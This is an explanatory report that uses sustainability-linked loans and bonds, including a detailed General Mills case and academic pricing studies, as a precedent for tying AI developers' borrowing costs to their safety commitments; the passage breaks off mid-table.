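# Sustainability-linked loans and bonds as a precedent for tying AI developers' borrowing costs to safety

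## What are sustainability-linked loans and bonds, and why are they compared with AI safety commitments?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will apply. The research organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these frameworks share several commitments. Developers commit to running evaluations that show whether a model is nearing the point where it could enable severe harm. As a model approaches that point, they commit to protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft and to adding safeguards against misuse. They also set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards fall short.

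The developer writes all of this itself and can rewrite it. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, urged Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its framework. The same index credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits, so the company is not an obvious laggard.

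An AI developer can easily abandon a safety pledge that it is free to edit. Some people therefore look for contracts under which a developer would lose money if it weakened its safeguards. For example, a lender and a developer could agree to a loan or bond whose interest rate rises if the developer misses a stated safety target. Such safety-linked debt appears not to exist yet, as no public example had surfaced by December 2026.

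But lenders have written the same kind of contract about other matters for most of a decade. A sustainability-linked loan (SLL) is a bank loan whose interest margin changes with the borrower's results on stated sustainability measures. A sustainability-linked bond (SLB) is a bond whose payments change if the issuer misses stated sustainability targets. Borrowers can use the money from either for any purpose, unlike the proceeds of green bonds, which must go to environmental projects.

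Sustainability-linked debt is compared with AI safety commitments because corporate climate goals start out much like AI safety frameworks. The company chooses the goal, words it, reports on it and can quietly drop it. A sustainability-linked contract adds a number, a date, an outside checker and a financial penalty for missing the goal. AI safety frameworks often don't have these features. The Future of Life Institute complains that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A lender would need at least the thresholds and the audits before it could work out how much interest to charge.

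### The nearest proposal for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in January 2026, proposes "AI catastrophe bonds", the closest published design to safety-linked debt. A catastrophe bond is insurance in the form of a bond. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly coupon (the interest on a bond). If a defined disaster happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to cover the damage, and the investors lose that amount.

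In this design the coupon has a base rate and a surcharge that rises or falls with the developer's safety practices, as scored by an independent "Catastrophic Risk Index". Nobody has built the index, although the commentary suggests evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research as possible sources for it. The figures are guesses. If the fund's expected loss is 2% a year and investors demand four to six times that on top, the coupon would be 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying about $10 million a year could then support $350 million to $500 million of cover.

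Only the surcharge resembles a sustainability-linked loan. The developer cannot spend the money raised by a catastrophe bond, because it has to remain available in case of a disaster. Safety-linked debt would be ordinary borrowing that the developer could spend on data centres, salaries or anything else, and its interest rate would depend on the developer's conduct, whether or not anything went wrong.

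### Origins

Banks began making sustainability-linked loans around 2017. Companies raised $62 billion through them in the first nine months of 2019, more than in all of 2018, according to Bloomberg data in BakeryandSnacks' *General Mills joins financial revolution with sustainability-linked revolving credit facility* (2021). A 2019 bond from the Italian energy company Enel is usually credited as the first sustainability-linked bond, although a Chinese issuer sold one in December 2018.

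In *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers (2024) present these bonds as a possible answer to the complaint that a company has no direct financial reason to keep behaving well once it has sold a green bond. They count 722 sustainability-linked bonds sold between 2018 and March 2024, with a total face value of $273 billion. Half came from Europe, a third from Asia and 12% from North America. Yearly sales have fallen from an early peak.

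Sustainability-linked loans spread because almost any company can use them. A green loan must fund a green project, and many companies have none. By 2023 the volume of sustainability-linked loans far exceeded that of loans with earmarked proceeds, according to Slaughter and May's *A Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* (2023), a law firm's handbook for company treasurers. The loans are meant to reward improvement from any starting point, and the market's own guidance sets no minimum standard of past performance and excludes no industry, although borrowers in controversial sectors should expect more questions.

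### One bond from sale to maturity

On October 14, 2021, General Mills, the American food company that makes Cheerios, issued a $500 million sustainability-linked bond, which Feldhütter and colleagues use as their typical case. General Mills promised to repay the money after ten years. Until then it pays bondholders 2.25% interest a year, called the coupon, in payments of $5.625 million every six months.

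So far this is a conventional bond. The unusual part is a clause about greenhouse gases, and four terms describe how it works.

The key performance indicator (KPI) is the quantity being measured, here the company's "scope 1 and 2" emissions. Scope 1 covers the company's direct emissions, mostly from burning fuel, and scope 2 covers the emissions from producing the energy it buys. The baseline is the starting value from which improvement is measured, here the company's 2020 emissions. ISS ESG's *Second Party Opinion* (2021), a review that General Mills commissioned before the sale, gives the baseline as "747 metric tons", which must be a slip for 747,000, since its own table shows 0.75 million. The sustainability performance target (SPT) is the level the KPI must reach, here at least 21% below the baseline, or roughly 590,000 tonnes. The observation date, as of which performance is compared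 with the target, was May 25, 2025, the end of the company's financial year.

If General Mills missed the target, the coupon would rise from 2.25% to 2.50% from April 14, 2026. Bankers call this increase a coupon step-up. It is 25 basis points (bp), or hundredths of a percentage point, which is the most common size. On $500 million, the step-up would cost General Mills an extra $1.25 million a year.

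| Payments by General Mills | Target met | Target missed |
|---|---|---|
| Each half-year to April 2026 (9 payments) | $5.625 million | $5.625 million |
| Each half-year from October 2026 (11 payments) | $5.625 million | $6.25 million |
| Total interest over ten years | $112.5 million | $119.375 million |
| Repayment in October 2031 | $500 million | $500 million |

The clause's maximum cost was therefore just under $6.9 million, spread over five and a half years, if the bond ran its full term. General Mills had net sales of $17.6 billion in its 2020 financial year.

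Under the terms that ISS ESG reproduces, the coupon rises if the company misses the emissions target, fails to publish an outside verification of the result by a set date, or fails to send formal notice that it has met the target. A company therefore cannot avoid the higher coupon by withholding bad results. However, the company reserved the right to exclude certain large acquisitions and changes in the law from its calculation.

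The choice of KPI matters as much as the size of the cut. Scope 1 and 2 emissions made up about 4% of General Mills' total in 2020. The other 96% was scope 3, the emissions of suppliers, farms, hauliers and customers, which the bond's target excludes. The company explained that accounting rules for scope 3 measures such as regenerative agriculture were still in development, whereas scope 1 and 2 had clear methods and were within its control. That is a fair reason, but it meant that the bond tied the company's borrowing costs to the emissions it could most easily count.

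General Mills passed the test comfortably. Its *Global Responsibility Report 2026* (2026) puts scope 1 and 2 emissions in the 2025 financial year at 355,000 tonnes, 55% below the 2020 baseline of 793,000 tonnes. The company had meanwhile restated that baseline upwards, but the 2025 figure is also less than half of the original baseline. The whole fall came from scope 2 emissions, which dropped from 461,000 tonnes to 16,000. Scope 1 emissions rose slightly, from 332,000 tonnes to 339,000.

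Much of General Mills's scope 2 result depends on its use of "market-based" accounting, which counts contracts for renewable power, including certificates that a company can buy to match its electricity use. The company says it has covered 98% of its electricity use with such certificates and direct measures at its sites. The bond's terms allowed this, and Apex Companies, an outside firm, verifies the emissions figures every year. Based on these figures, the coupon should have stayed at 2.25% after April 2026, provided the company also published the verification and sent the notice on time.

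### How a loan differs

General Mills had signed a sustainability-linked loan six months before the bond. It was a five-year revolving credit facility, which let the company draw, repay and redraw up to $2.7 billion. The borrower in such a facility pays interest on what it has drawn and usually a smaller fee on what it has not. According to Mayer Brown's *US Interest in Sustainability-Linked Loans on the Rise* (2021), both the interest rate and the fees depend on the company's cuts in scope 1 and 2 emissions and its use of renewable electricity. Feldhütter and colleagues put the maximum penalty on a General Mills sustainability-linked loan at 10 bp, but they give the loan's size as $1 billion, which does not match this facility.

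Interest on a corporate loan is normally a market reference rate, which rises and falls for all borrowers, plus a margin that reflects the borrower's own credit risk. In a sustainability-linked loan, a clause called the margin ratchet adjusts the margin according to the borrower's sustainability results, usually by only a few basis points.

Suppose a company has borrowed $1 billion at a margin of 1.50%, with a ratchet of 5 bp either way. These numbers are invented but typical. At the end of each year, the company calculates its KPI and an outside reviewer checks the figure. The company then sends its lenders a compliance certificate, which is a signed statement of its performance against that year's target, with the reviewer's report attached. If it met the target, the margin for the next period falls to 1.45%, which saves the company $500,000 over a year. If it missed, the margin rises to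 1.55%, which adds the same amount to its interest bill. Each year has a new target, so one miss need not raise the margin permanently.

The General Mills bond had one test in ten years, and its coupon could only go up. Loans typically have a test every year, and the margin can often go up or down. Some also have a neutral band, in which a middling result leaves the margin unchanged. According to Slaughter and May, loans now commonly have two or three KPIs. The contract then has to specify what happens when the borrower meets only some of the targets. It might, for instance, give each KPI its own share of the 5 bp.

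### The five core components

No law defines a sustainability-linked loan. The working definition comes from voluntary guidelines that three trade associations of the loan market, for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, for the United States and for Asia-Pacific, first published in 2019 and have revised since. The version of March 2025, the LMA's *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), has five core components. (The LMA is the Loan Market Association, the first of the three bodies.)

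1. Selection of KPIs: the borrower chooses measures that are material to its core business, that it can quantify by a consistent method and that lenders can compare with a benchmark.
2. Calibration of SPTs: borrower and lenders agree on ambitious targets, normally one per KPI for every year of the loan, that go beyond both business as usual and what regulation already requires.
3. Loan characteristics: the financial or structural terms of the loan, most often the margin, can vary according to whether the borrower reaches the targets.
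4. Reporting: at least once a year the borrower gives its lenders current KPI figures and a statement of its performance against the targets.
5. Verification: a qualified outside reviewer, such as an auditor or an environmental consultant, checks the borrower's performance against each target whenever the result could change the terms.

Lenders interpret these components differently. Slaughter and May report that one bank may accept a loan as sustainability-linked when another would not. Some borrowers have signed "sleeping" loans, which include terms for adjusting the margin but no KPIs or targets. The 2023 guidance allows these only in exceptional cases, gives the parties twelve months to add the KPIs and targets, and bars them from calling the loan sustainability-linked until they do.

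The part of these contracts most relevant to AI frameworks is how they treat promises the borrower has already made in public. Talks about KPIs usually begin with those promises. Under the same guidance, the loan's targets should be at least as ambitious as the ones the company has announced, and the contract should allow for an update so that they never fall behind. Most of these loans also have a "rendez-vous" clause, which lists the events, such as a large merger or a drastic change in regulation, that reopen the sustainability terms. The company must then negotiate an amendment with the lenders, because it cannot revise a loan agreement alone the way it can revise a document on its own website.

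### Why a missed target is not a default

A default is a breach of contract serious enough to let lenders demand their money back early, and a default on one debt often counts as a default on others. Missing a sustainability target is not normally a default, because the borrower has promised only to pay one rate if it reaches the target and another if it does not. In the framework for the General Mills bond, the stated consequence of a miss is a step-up in the coupon. Refusing to pay the higher coupon would be a failure to pay interest like any other.

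Lenders and borrowers both have reasons to prefer this arrangement. A lender that called in a loan over a missed emissions target would risk not being repaid, for the sake of something that may have little to do with the borrower's solvency. A borrower would be foolish to risk having to repay the loan suddenly in return for a few basis points off the margin.

If safety-linked debt had the same structure, a developer could drop a safeguard, pay the higher rate and carry on. That is a weaker consequence than the frameworks themselves set out, since METR found that they include conditions for halting development and deployment altogether. A lender could not halt either one. It could only charge the extra interest, so the restraint on the developer would depend on how large that interest was.

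## Is the penalty large enough to change a borrower's decision?

General Mills stood to lose at most $6.9 million on its bond by missing the emissions target. Whether a penalty of that size changes a company's behaviour depends on how much it would cost to reach the target and how much the company's own effort affects the result. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reduces this to a single condition.

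### When effort pays

Their model has one company and one period. The company sells a bond at the start and repays it at the end, with a penalty, G, if it has missed its target. In between, it can make an effort to meet the target, such as replacing its boilers, at a cost of f. Effort raises the chance of meeting the target from p0 to p1, but doesn't guarantee it.

By the time the company makes this choice it has already sold the bond, so the sale price is the same either way and drops out of the comparison. Only the costs still to come matter:

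- Without effort, the company expects to pay a penalty worth G(1 − p0)/(1 + R) in today's money, where R is the interest rate.
- With effort, it expects to pay a penalty worth G(1 − p1)/(1 + R), plus f.

Effort is the cheaper course if the second total is below the first. Subtracting one from the other leaves the condition:

G(p1 − p0)/(1 + R) > f

In words, the fall in the expected penalty must exceed the cost of the effort.

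The $6.9 million that General Mills stood to lose was worth about $5.8 million on the day of the sale, discounted at the bond's rate of 2.25%. With that figure in place of G/(1 + R), the most the company could sensibly spend depends on the two probabilities.

| Chance of success without effort | Chance of success with effort | Most that effort can cost and still pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $5.8 million |
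| 20% | 80% | $3.5 million |
| 61% | 86% | $1.5 million |
| 90% | 100% | $0.6 million |

The 61% and 86% are market averages that Feldhütter and colleagues estimated by assuming that issuers either keep to their past trend or double their rate of improvement. The other probabilities are invented. The target required cutting annual emissions by about 157,000 tonnes, so $5.8 million is $37 a tonne and $1.5 million is about $9 a tonne.

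The table also shows why the effect of a step-up depends on the difficulty of the target as well as the size of the penalty. Even a large penalty gives a company no reason to try harder if it would meet its target anyway or has no hope of meeting it.

Investors who care about emissions may pay more for a bond that makes a cut more likely, but this does not change the condition, because the company receives the extra money at the sale and keeps it whether or not it then makes the effort. If the extra money exceeds f, bondholders have covered the full cost of the effort and given shareholders a profit.

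Berrada and colleagues also show that a discount for success creates the same incentive as an equal penalty for failure, because the incentive depends on the difference between what the borrower pays in each case. A margin ratchet that lowers the rate by 5 bp for success and raises it by 5 bp for failure therefore creates the same incentive as a 10 bp penalty.

They believe the average bond passes the test, because issuers' emissions relative to revenue fell faster after the sale than those of other companies. This evidence is indirect because outsiders cannot see f. Companies that already planned to cut emissions may also be the ones that chose to issue the bonds.

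### How large the penalties are

Feldhütter and colleagues counted 427 bonds with a coupon step-up. The step-up was exactly 25 bp for 52% of them, smaller for 28% and larger for 18%. To judge how much the penalties matter to a company, they compared them with its total interest bill. For General Mills, the maximum yearly penalties on the bond and the loan together came to 0.52% of the $430.9 million it spent on interest in 2021, counting the loan as $1 billion. If the company had fully drawn its $2.7 billion facility, the share would have been about 0.9%.

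Enel uses these bonds more heavily, but its penalty was a similar share of its interest expenses. When it missed an emissions target, the 25 bp step-up applied to ten bonds at once and cost about €25 million a year, or 0.44% of those expenses. Feldhütter and colleagues conclude from the General Mills figures that the penalties are too small to affect that company materially.

The penalty is also smaller than the stated step-up suggests, because the higher rate applies only after the observation date. The cement company Holcim sold an €850 million bond in 2020 with a step-up of 75 bp, three times the usual size. But the target date is 2030 and the bond matures in 2031, so missing the target would add only about one year of higher interest, or roughly €6.4 million. *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) found that larger penalties tend to come with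 later target dates. In a sample of 145 bonds described below, the average step-up was 25.7 bp and could apply for 3.0 years of a 7.1-year life, which is equivalent to about 11 bp a year over the whole life.

A penalty that is a small share of the interest bill could still change a decision, though its size suggests that the board will not worry much about it. The condition depends on how large the penalty is relative to the cost of a particular project. A penalty of $1.5 million could tip the decision on an efficiency scheme that almost pays for itself, but it would not justify rebuilding a factory.

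### Do issuers come out ahead even if they fail?

If investors accept a lower interest rate because of a bond's sustainability label, the company might save more from the lower rate than it could lose by missing the target. After the sale, the company would have the same incentive to meet the target, since it keeps the saving either way. But these terms would attract companies that had no intention of trying to meet it.

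Kölbel and Lambillon (2022) concluded in *Who pays for sustainability?* that such a "free lunch" existed. They paired 145 sustainability-linked bonds with conventional bonds from the same issuers, matching currency, coupon type and seniority (place in the queue for repayment if the company fails) exactly, and issue date, maturity and size as closely as possible. At issue, the sustainability-linked bonds had yields (annual returns to a buyer at the price paid) that were 9 bp lower on average. Kölbel and Lambillon multiplied each gap by the bond's size and lifetime and found an average saving of $7.1 million, compared with an average maximum penalty of $4.1 million. On these figures, the average issuer gained $3 million even if it missed every target.

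The result is fragile. The 9 bp gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only 64 of the 145 bonds saved their issuers more than the penalty would cost. At 9.1 bp, the average issue of $408 million over 7.1 years would save $2.6 million, less than the $3.1 million the average step-up would cost on the same bond. A minority of large or long-dated bonds with wide gaps must therefore account for much of the published average of $7.1 million.

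Timing is a bigger problem. Kölbel and Lambillon allowed up to five years between the two issue dates in a pair, and the sustainability-linked bond was issued an average of 528 days after the conventional one. Feldhütter and colleagues point out that the average issue date was March 2020 for the conventional bonds, when Covid shocked the markets, and September 2021 for the sustainability-linked bonds, when markets were calmer. A company's borrowing costs can change a lot in that time for reasons unrelated to sustainability.

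Sustainability-linked bonds sold in 2021 yielded 34 bp less than the bonds they were matched with, while those sold in the first half of 2022, when interest rates were rising, yielded 42 bp more. The 9 bp average is roughly what remains after these two gaps offset each other. The sustainability-linked label can hardly explain a swing of 76 bp.

Kölbel and Lambillon tried to correct for this by adjusting for general interest rates and credit conditions. The average gap then widened to about 22 bp and became statistically significant, although they still found no saving in 2022. But a market-wide adjustment cannot account for changes in an individual company's credit risk.

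Feldhütter and colleagues avoided the timing problem by using the secondary market, where investors trade bonds after the original sale. For each trading day they compared a sustainability-linked bond with two conventional bonds from the same company, normally one that matured sooner and one that matured later, and interpolated between their yields. Their final sample had 75 bonds and ran from April 2020 to March 2024.

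They isolated the label premium using 24 bonds whose issuers must donate to charity or buy carbon offsets if they miss their targets. Bondholders never receive these penalties, so a lower yield should reflect the label alone. Yields on these bonds were 1.9 bp lower. They also estimated, from issuer characteristics, a premium of about 1.2 bp for bonds whose penalties do go to investors. On a $500 million bond, that premium saves the issuer $60,000 a year, while the step-up for missing the target costs $1.25 million a year.

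They then looked at the full price of bonds in the second group. Investors paid 58 cents more per $100 of face value than for an equivalent conventional bond, while the possible penalties added up to $1.04. A company certain to miss its target would therefore lose money by issuing one of these bonds instead of a conventional one. The 58-cent premium disappeared when the researchers allowed for how easily each bond trades.

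This rules out a free lunch for issuers on average, but not a smaller gain. Investors paid about 6 of the 58 cents for the label and 52 for the chance of receiving penalty payments. Given the estimated chance that issuers would miss their targets, those payments were worth only about 10 to 30 cents. Feldhütter and colleagues suggest that investors paid the difference as a kind of insurance premium, because the bonds pay more when companies fall behind on sustainability. The difference is statistically significant only under the assumption that issuers try harder after the sale than before.

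### Why the third study finds mispricing in both directions

Like Kölbel and Lambillon, Berrada and colleagues used prices at issue, but they did not pair bonds. For each of 146 bonds, they calculated two limits between which a sensible price lies. The upper limit is the fair price if the company is certain to pay the penalty, and the lower limit is the fair price if it is certain not to. They based both on the average yields of companies in the same sector with the same credit rating and currency.

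They found that 36% of the bonds sold above the upper limit, meaning buyers paid more than the bonds would be worth even if the issuer were certain to miss its target. Another 53% sold below the lower limit, as if the chance of extra interest made a bond less valuable. Only about one in nine sold between the two limits.

This much variation suggests that sector averages are too coarse for this purpose. For the General Mills bond, the two limits would differ by about $1.16 per $100 of face value. An error of about 13 basis points in the assumed yield changes the price of a ten-year bond by that much, and Feldhütter and colleagues object that yields vary widely among companies with the same rating.

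The measure of overpricing does contain some information. Bonds that scored one standard deviation (a unit of typical variation) higher on it returned about 0.6 percentage points less over the next 20 trading days. When the issue was large relative to the company, overpricing was also associated with a rise in the company's share price, as one would expect if bondholders had overpaid to the benefit of shareholders.

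Berrada and colleagues also identify an error that makes discounts look more common than they are. Analysts usually calculate the yield on a sustainability-linked bond as though the issuer will never pay the step-up. But a buyer who sees some chance of a step-up will accept a lower starting coupon. A fairly priced bond therefore appears to give the issuer a discount. Berrada and colleagues call this discount "illusory" because the issuer can expect to pay it back in penalties.

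The average step-up on the 145 paired bonds was worth about 11 bp a year over the life of the bond. If the chance of a miss was between 14% and 39%, the range that Feldhütter and colleagues estimate, a fair price would show a discount of 1.5 to 4 bp with no real saving. Kölbel and Lambillon avoid this illusion when they compare the dollar savings with the full penalty, but the 9 bp premium includes it.

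The same-day comparison is the most convincing of the three because it holds both the issuer and the date constant. However, it uses the prices at which investors later trade, while an issuer receives the price at the original sale. Berrada and colleagues find that most mispricing disappears within 20 trading days, so some issuers may have made a gain that later prices no longer reflect.

### Do investors pay for a larger penalty?

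If investors pay more for a bond with a larger penalty, a company has a reason to offer one. Feldhütter and colleagues found that they do, and that each extra dollar of possible penalty was associated with a price about $1.10 higher. That is more than a dollar that may never be paid should be worth, but the margin of error extends down to about 50 cents, which would be plausible. Kölbel and Lambillon found no link between the size of the step-up and the yield at issue, but noise in the bond pairs they compared could easily hide one.

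In *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq (2026) scored the contracts of 915 bonds on how firmly they bind the issuer. They found that 92% contain clauses on penalty triggers, reporting and outside assurance. They also compared each bond's spread (its yield above the risk-free rate) with that of a conventional bond from the same issuer or its parent company. The spread was 3.7 to 10.0 bp lower for each standard deviation increase in enforceability. These estimates are only marginally precise and weaken under stricter matching, and Long and colleagues do not claim that firmer contracts cause lower borrowing costs.

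Those figures come from the August 2026 version, which supersedes two drafts with much larger effects. The earliest, *Beyond Green Claims*, reported a reduction of 70 to 75 bp, and the next reported about 50 bp. In the second draft, Long and colleagues also reported that bonds with a step-up clause had spreads 49 bp lower at issue than bonds without one, while the size of the step-up made no detectable difference. They concluded that investors price the existence of a penalty but not its amount.

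The August 2026 version does not list that conclusion among its main findings, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A 49 bp discount is more than four times what the average step-up in Kölbel and Lambillon's sample would be worth even if the issuer were certain to pay it. The discount more likely arises because sounder companies use standard terms. The draft's measure of penalty size, the headline step-up, also leaves out how many years the step-up applies, whereas Feldhütter and colleagues added up all the payments. Their evidence that size matters is better, though it comes from far fewer bonds.

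### Why step-ups stay small

A company may gain nothing by offering a larger penalty, even if investors price it correctly. In *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Lefournier (2023) argues that an issuer cannot significantly lower its cost of capital by changing the size of the step-up, how long it applies or the chance of triggering it. Once investors account for the step-up they expect to receive, a sustainability-linked bond should cost the borrower the same as an ordinary bond.

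Suppose a seven-year bond has a 100 bp step-up for its last three years if the company misses its target, and everyone puts the chance of a miss at 30%. Investors expect the step-up to add an average of 13 bp a year over the bond's life, so they accept a starting coupon 13 bp lower. The company has taken on more risk by offering four times the usual step-up, but its expected saving is zero. The investors have exchanged certain income for income that depends on the company missing its target. By this logic, neither side has much reason to ask for a large step-up.

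GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds* argues, by contrast, that investors would accept lower spreads if issuers offered substantial step-ups with demanding targets, and that an issuer that then met its target would keep the lower spread.

The two arguments rest on different assumptions about what the company knows. In the same example, suppose investors still see a 30% chance of a miss but the company knows the true chance is 5%. The company saves 13 bp a year and expects to pay back only 2 bp, for a gain of about 11 bp. With an ordinary 25 bp step-up, the gain would be less than 3 bp. A company that is more confident than its investors should therefore want a large step-up, and could use one to prove its confidence. Since only 18% of step-ups exceed 25 bp, either few companies are that confident or few expect investors to accept a lower rate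 in return for a larger step-up.

Berrada and colleagues argue that issuing such a bond doesn't always show that a company is committed. If environmentally minded investors pay a premium larger than the cost of the effort, every company has a reason to issue one, committed or not. Issuing reveals commitment only when the effort costs more than investors will pay for it, so that the company bears part of the cost itself.

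The usual reply to these calculations is that the real penalty is damage to the borrower's reputation, not the higher coupon. Kölbel and Lambillon suggest that a sustainability-linked bond may be a public commitment, so that backing out would harm the issuer's reputation in addition to any extra interest. Franklin (2025) writes in *Enforceability of Sustainable Finance Commitments* that the contractual remedies are intentionally limited and that market and reputational considerations matter most in practice. He reports near-uniform adherence to the commitments, but easy targets would produce the same result.

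In the condition, any damage a miss does to the borrower's reputation adds to G. Suppose that General Mills could have raised its chance of success from 61% to 86% by spending $10 million. For the spending to be worthwhile, a miss would have to cost the company at least $40 million in present value. The bond's penalty accounted for $5.8 million of this, so damage to the company's reputation would have had to cost it about $34 million, nearly six times as much.

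Nobody has measured that damage, and only part of it would come from the bond, because a company that has announced a climate target already faces embarrassment if it misses. The bond adds only the embarrassment that comes from a contract, a fixed date and an outside check. Kölbel and Lambillon offer some support for such an effect. They find that an issuer's first sustainability-linked bond had a yield discount about 30 bp larger than its later ones, as if investors had learned something from the first. But this estimate comes from the same badly timed pairs. Long and colleagues find that spreads react little, and inconsistently, when issuers disclose their progress or fail to. If missing a target seriously harms a company's reputation, the harm probably comes from customers, employees or the press, because bondholders have shown little sign of minding.

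## Are the targets hard to meet?

The evidence on whether targets are hard enough for a step-up to matter is confusing, because "hard" can mean at least three things and the main studies measure different ones.

A target may be harder than the company's own trend, so that the company would miss it by improving at its past rate. It may be harder than the targets of similar companies. Or it may be sufficient for a climate goal, meaning that a company that meets it will have emissions low enough to fit a path that limits global warming. Suppose that companies in some industry have typically promised to cut emissions by 3% a year, and that the climate goal requires 4.5%. These invented companies would then get different verdicts:

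| | Past yearly cut | Target yearly cut | Harder than own trend? | Harder than peers' targets? | Enough for the climate goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 6% | 5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company B | 0% | 2% | Yes | No | No |
| Company C | 1% | 4% | Yes | Yes | No |

Company A has the most impressive target but could meet it even if its progress slowed, so a penalty for missing it has almost no effect. A penalty can influence Company B, which has the weakest target but would have to change something to reach it.

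### Compared with the company's own past

Feldhütter and colleagues estimated how likely issuers were to miss their targets by projecting each KPI forward from its own history. They used bonds whose issuers had published at least three past values. In their model, a KPI changes each year by a constant amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The drift (μ) is the average yearly change in the past, and the volatility (σ) is the typical size of the departures from that average. For a KPI that the company wants to reduce, with a latest value of G, a target of K and T years to go:

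chance of missing = 1 − Φ((K − G − μT) / (σ√T))

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. The square root appears because good and bad years partly cancel out.

General Mills's scope 1 and 2 emissions, for example, were 0.88 million tonnes in 2018, 0.71 million in 2019 and 0.75 million in 2020. The average yearly change (the drift) was −0.065 million tonnes, and the standard deviation of the yearly changes (the volatility) was about 0.15 million. Five more years at that drift would bring emissions down to 0.425 million tonnes, well below the target of 0.59 million. But that volatility adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.33 million tonnes over five years, which leaves a 31% chance of missing the target.

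Two yearly changes are very little data, and one good year accounts for the whole downward trend. Feldhütter and colleagues reduce this noise by weighting each target's own estimate at only 25% and the average across all targets at 75%. The method is therefore much more informative about the market than about any single bond.

They repeated the calculation under three assumptions about how companies behave after the sale. The General Mills column below applies the formula to the company's own history, without the averaging.

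| Assumption | General Mills alone | Average, all targets | Average, emissions targets | Average, other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same drift and volatility as before | 31% | 39% | 37% | 41% |
| Twice the rate of improvement | 7% | 14% | 16% | 11% |
| Twice the rate of improvement, half the volatility | under 1% | 14% | 15% | 12% |

The range runs from 39%, if selling the bond changes nothing, down to 14%, if the company doubles its past rate of improvement or, where the KPI had been getting worse, halts the decline. Halving the volatility as well hardly changes the average, because steadier progress helps companies that are on course to meet their targets but makes the others less likely to meet theirs by luck.

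Feldhütter and colleagues conclude that the targets are too soft. Only the 39% figure supports this, because the 14% figure already includes the extra effort that a good target is supposed to produce. The 39% should be compared with 50%, since a company would have an even chance of missing a target set exactly on its past trend. The average target therefore looks somewhat easier than business as usual, whereas the market's guidelines call for something harder. That criticism is fair, but it is far from proving that issuers cannot miss their targets.

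The estimate covers only 51 bonds, and it also has some biases. It uses chances recalculated on every trading day, so a company that had worked hard since selling its bond would look as though it had picked an easy target. A company may also make its cheapest emissions cuts first, in which case keeping to its past trend would take more effort every year.

### Compared with other companies

The closest thing to a peer comparison comes from the loan market. In *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?* (2023), Auzepy, Bannier and Martin identified 595 sustainability-linked loans made to listed companies in the European Union and the United States between 2017 and 2022. They could find information on the KPIs for 364 of these loans, and gave each one 0, 0.5 or 1 point on each of six features drawn from the loan market's own principles.

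| Feature | What earns a full point | Full point | No points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic relevance | KPIs match the company's published sustainability goals | 60% | 22% |
| Materiality | KPIs cover issues likely to affect finances in that industry | 30% | 42% |
| Measurability | KPIs have a clear number and method | 95% | 5% at most |
| Benchmarking | KPIs refer to an outside yardstick | 15% | 45% |
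| Pricing | Interest falls for success and rises for failure | 40% | 43% |
| External review | An outsider checks results at least once a year | 48% | 41% |

The average score was 3.47 out of 6, and only 11 loans got full marks. The average rose from 2.88 for loans made in 2017 to 3.71 for those made in 2022, but the 2017 figure covers only four loans. Loans with more KPIs tended to score lower.

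Benchmarking is the feature most directly related to how ambitious a target is. Without an outside benchmark, such as an industry standard, a national target or a climate scenario, a lender can hardly tell whether a target is demanding for that kind of company. But a loan earns the benchmarking point just for having a benchmark, even if its target compares badly with everyone else's. A high total score doesn't mean that the targets are hard, either. A company that copies a goal from its existing plans into a loan gets full marks for strategic relevance, even if it was already certain to reach that goal.

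Some of the low scores may also reflect limited disclosure. For most of the 43% of loans that scored zero on pricing, it was disclosed that the margin depended on sustainability results, but not how, so those loans may have had good penalties.

Auzepy and colleagues also matched companies that had taken out these loans with similar companies that had borrowed conventionally in the same year, and compared how their scores from the rating company MSCI changed afterwards. They found no significant difference between the two groups in overall, environmental, social or climate scores. One would expect this if most targets only reflected existing plans. But the evidence is weak because the scores are broad, and a company could meet a specific target on water use or workplace injuries without changing them much.

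### Targets tied to an outside rating

Some borrowers use an ESG rating instead of a physical measure. This is a rating agency's score for how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. Auzepy and colleagues examined 741 KPIs in loans and found that 9% were ESG ratings and another 7% were other outside assessments and certifications. The use of ratings fell steadily over the period they studied. Feldhütter and colleagues found that 65 of 722 bonds had a KPI tied to an ESG rating, and the coupon on these bonds could often either rise or fall.

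A rating has some advantages as a target. The borrower does not calculate it, the agency reviews it regularly, and many ratings compare a company with others in its industry. For these reasons, loans tied to ratings got full marks for external review in the scoring above.

It is hard to tell what a better rating means. Agencies often disagree about the same company, and their methods are opaque. A company's rating could rise because it published more policies or because the agency changed its formula, while its emissions stayed the same. Auzepy and colleagues gave no points for materiality to loans whose only KPI was a rating, because they could not tell which issues the rating reflected. Under the loan market's guidance, borrowers should explain why a chosen rating suits their business. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit that sets standards for climate-related debt, advises issuers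 not to use ratings at all.

### Compared with a climate goal

That advice comes from the Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a review of 768 bonds worth $279 billion, sold between December 2018 and November 2023. The reviewers checked whether each bond's targets were consistent with keeping warming well below 2°C, the aim of the Paris Agreement. To pass, a bond needed a target for greenhouse gas emissions that covered the main sources of emissions in its sector. The target could not rely on carbon offsets or on emissions per unit of revenue, which a company can lower by raising its prices. It also had to match an emissions path for the sector, either immediately or by 2030. Companies still too far from the path could pass if they had a credible plan for equivalent percentage cuts.

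Only 105 bonds passed, or 14%. The reviewers stopped at the first failure, so each of the others appears once in this table.

| Result | Bonds | Share |
|---|---|---|
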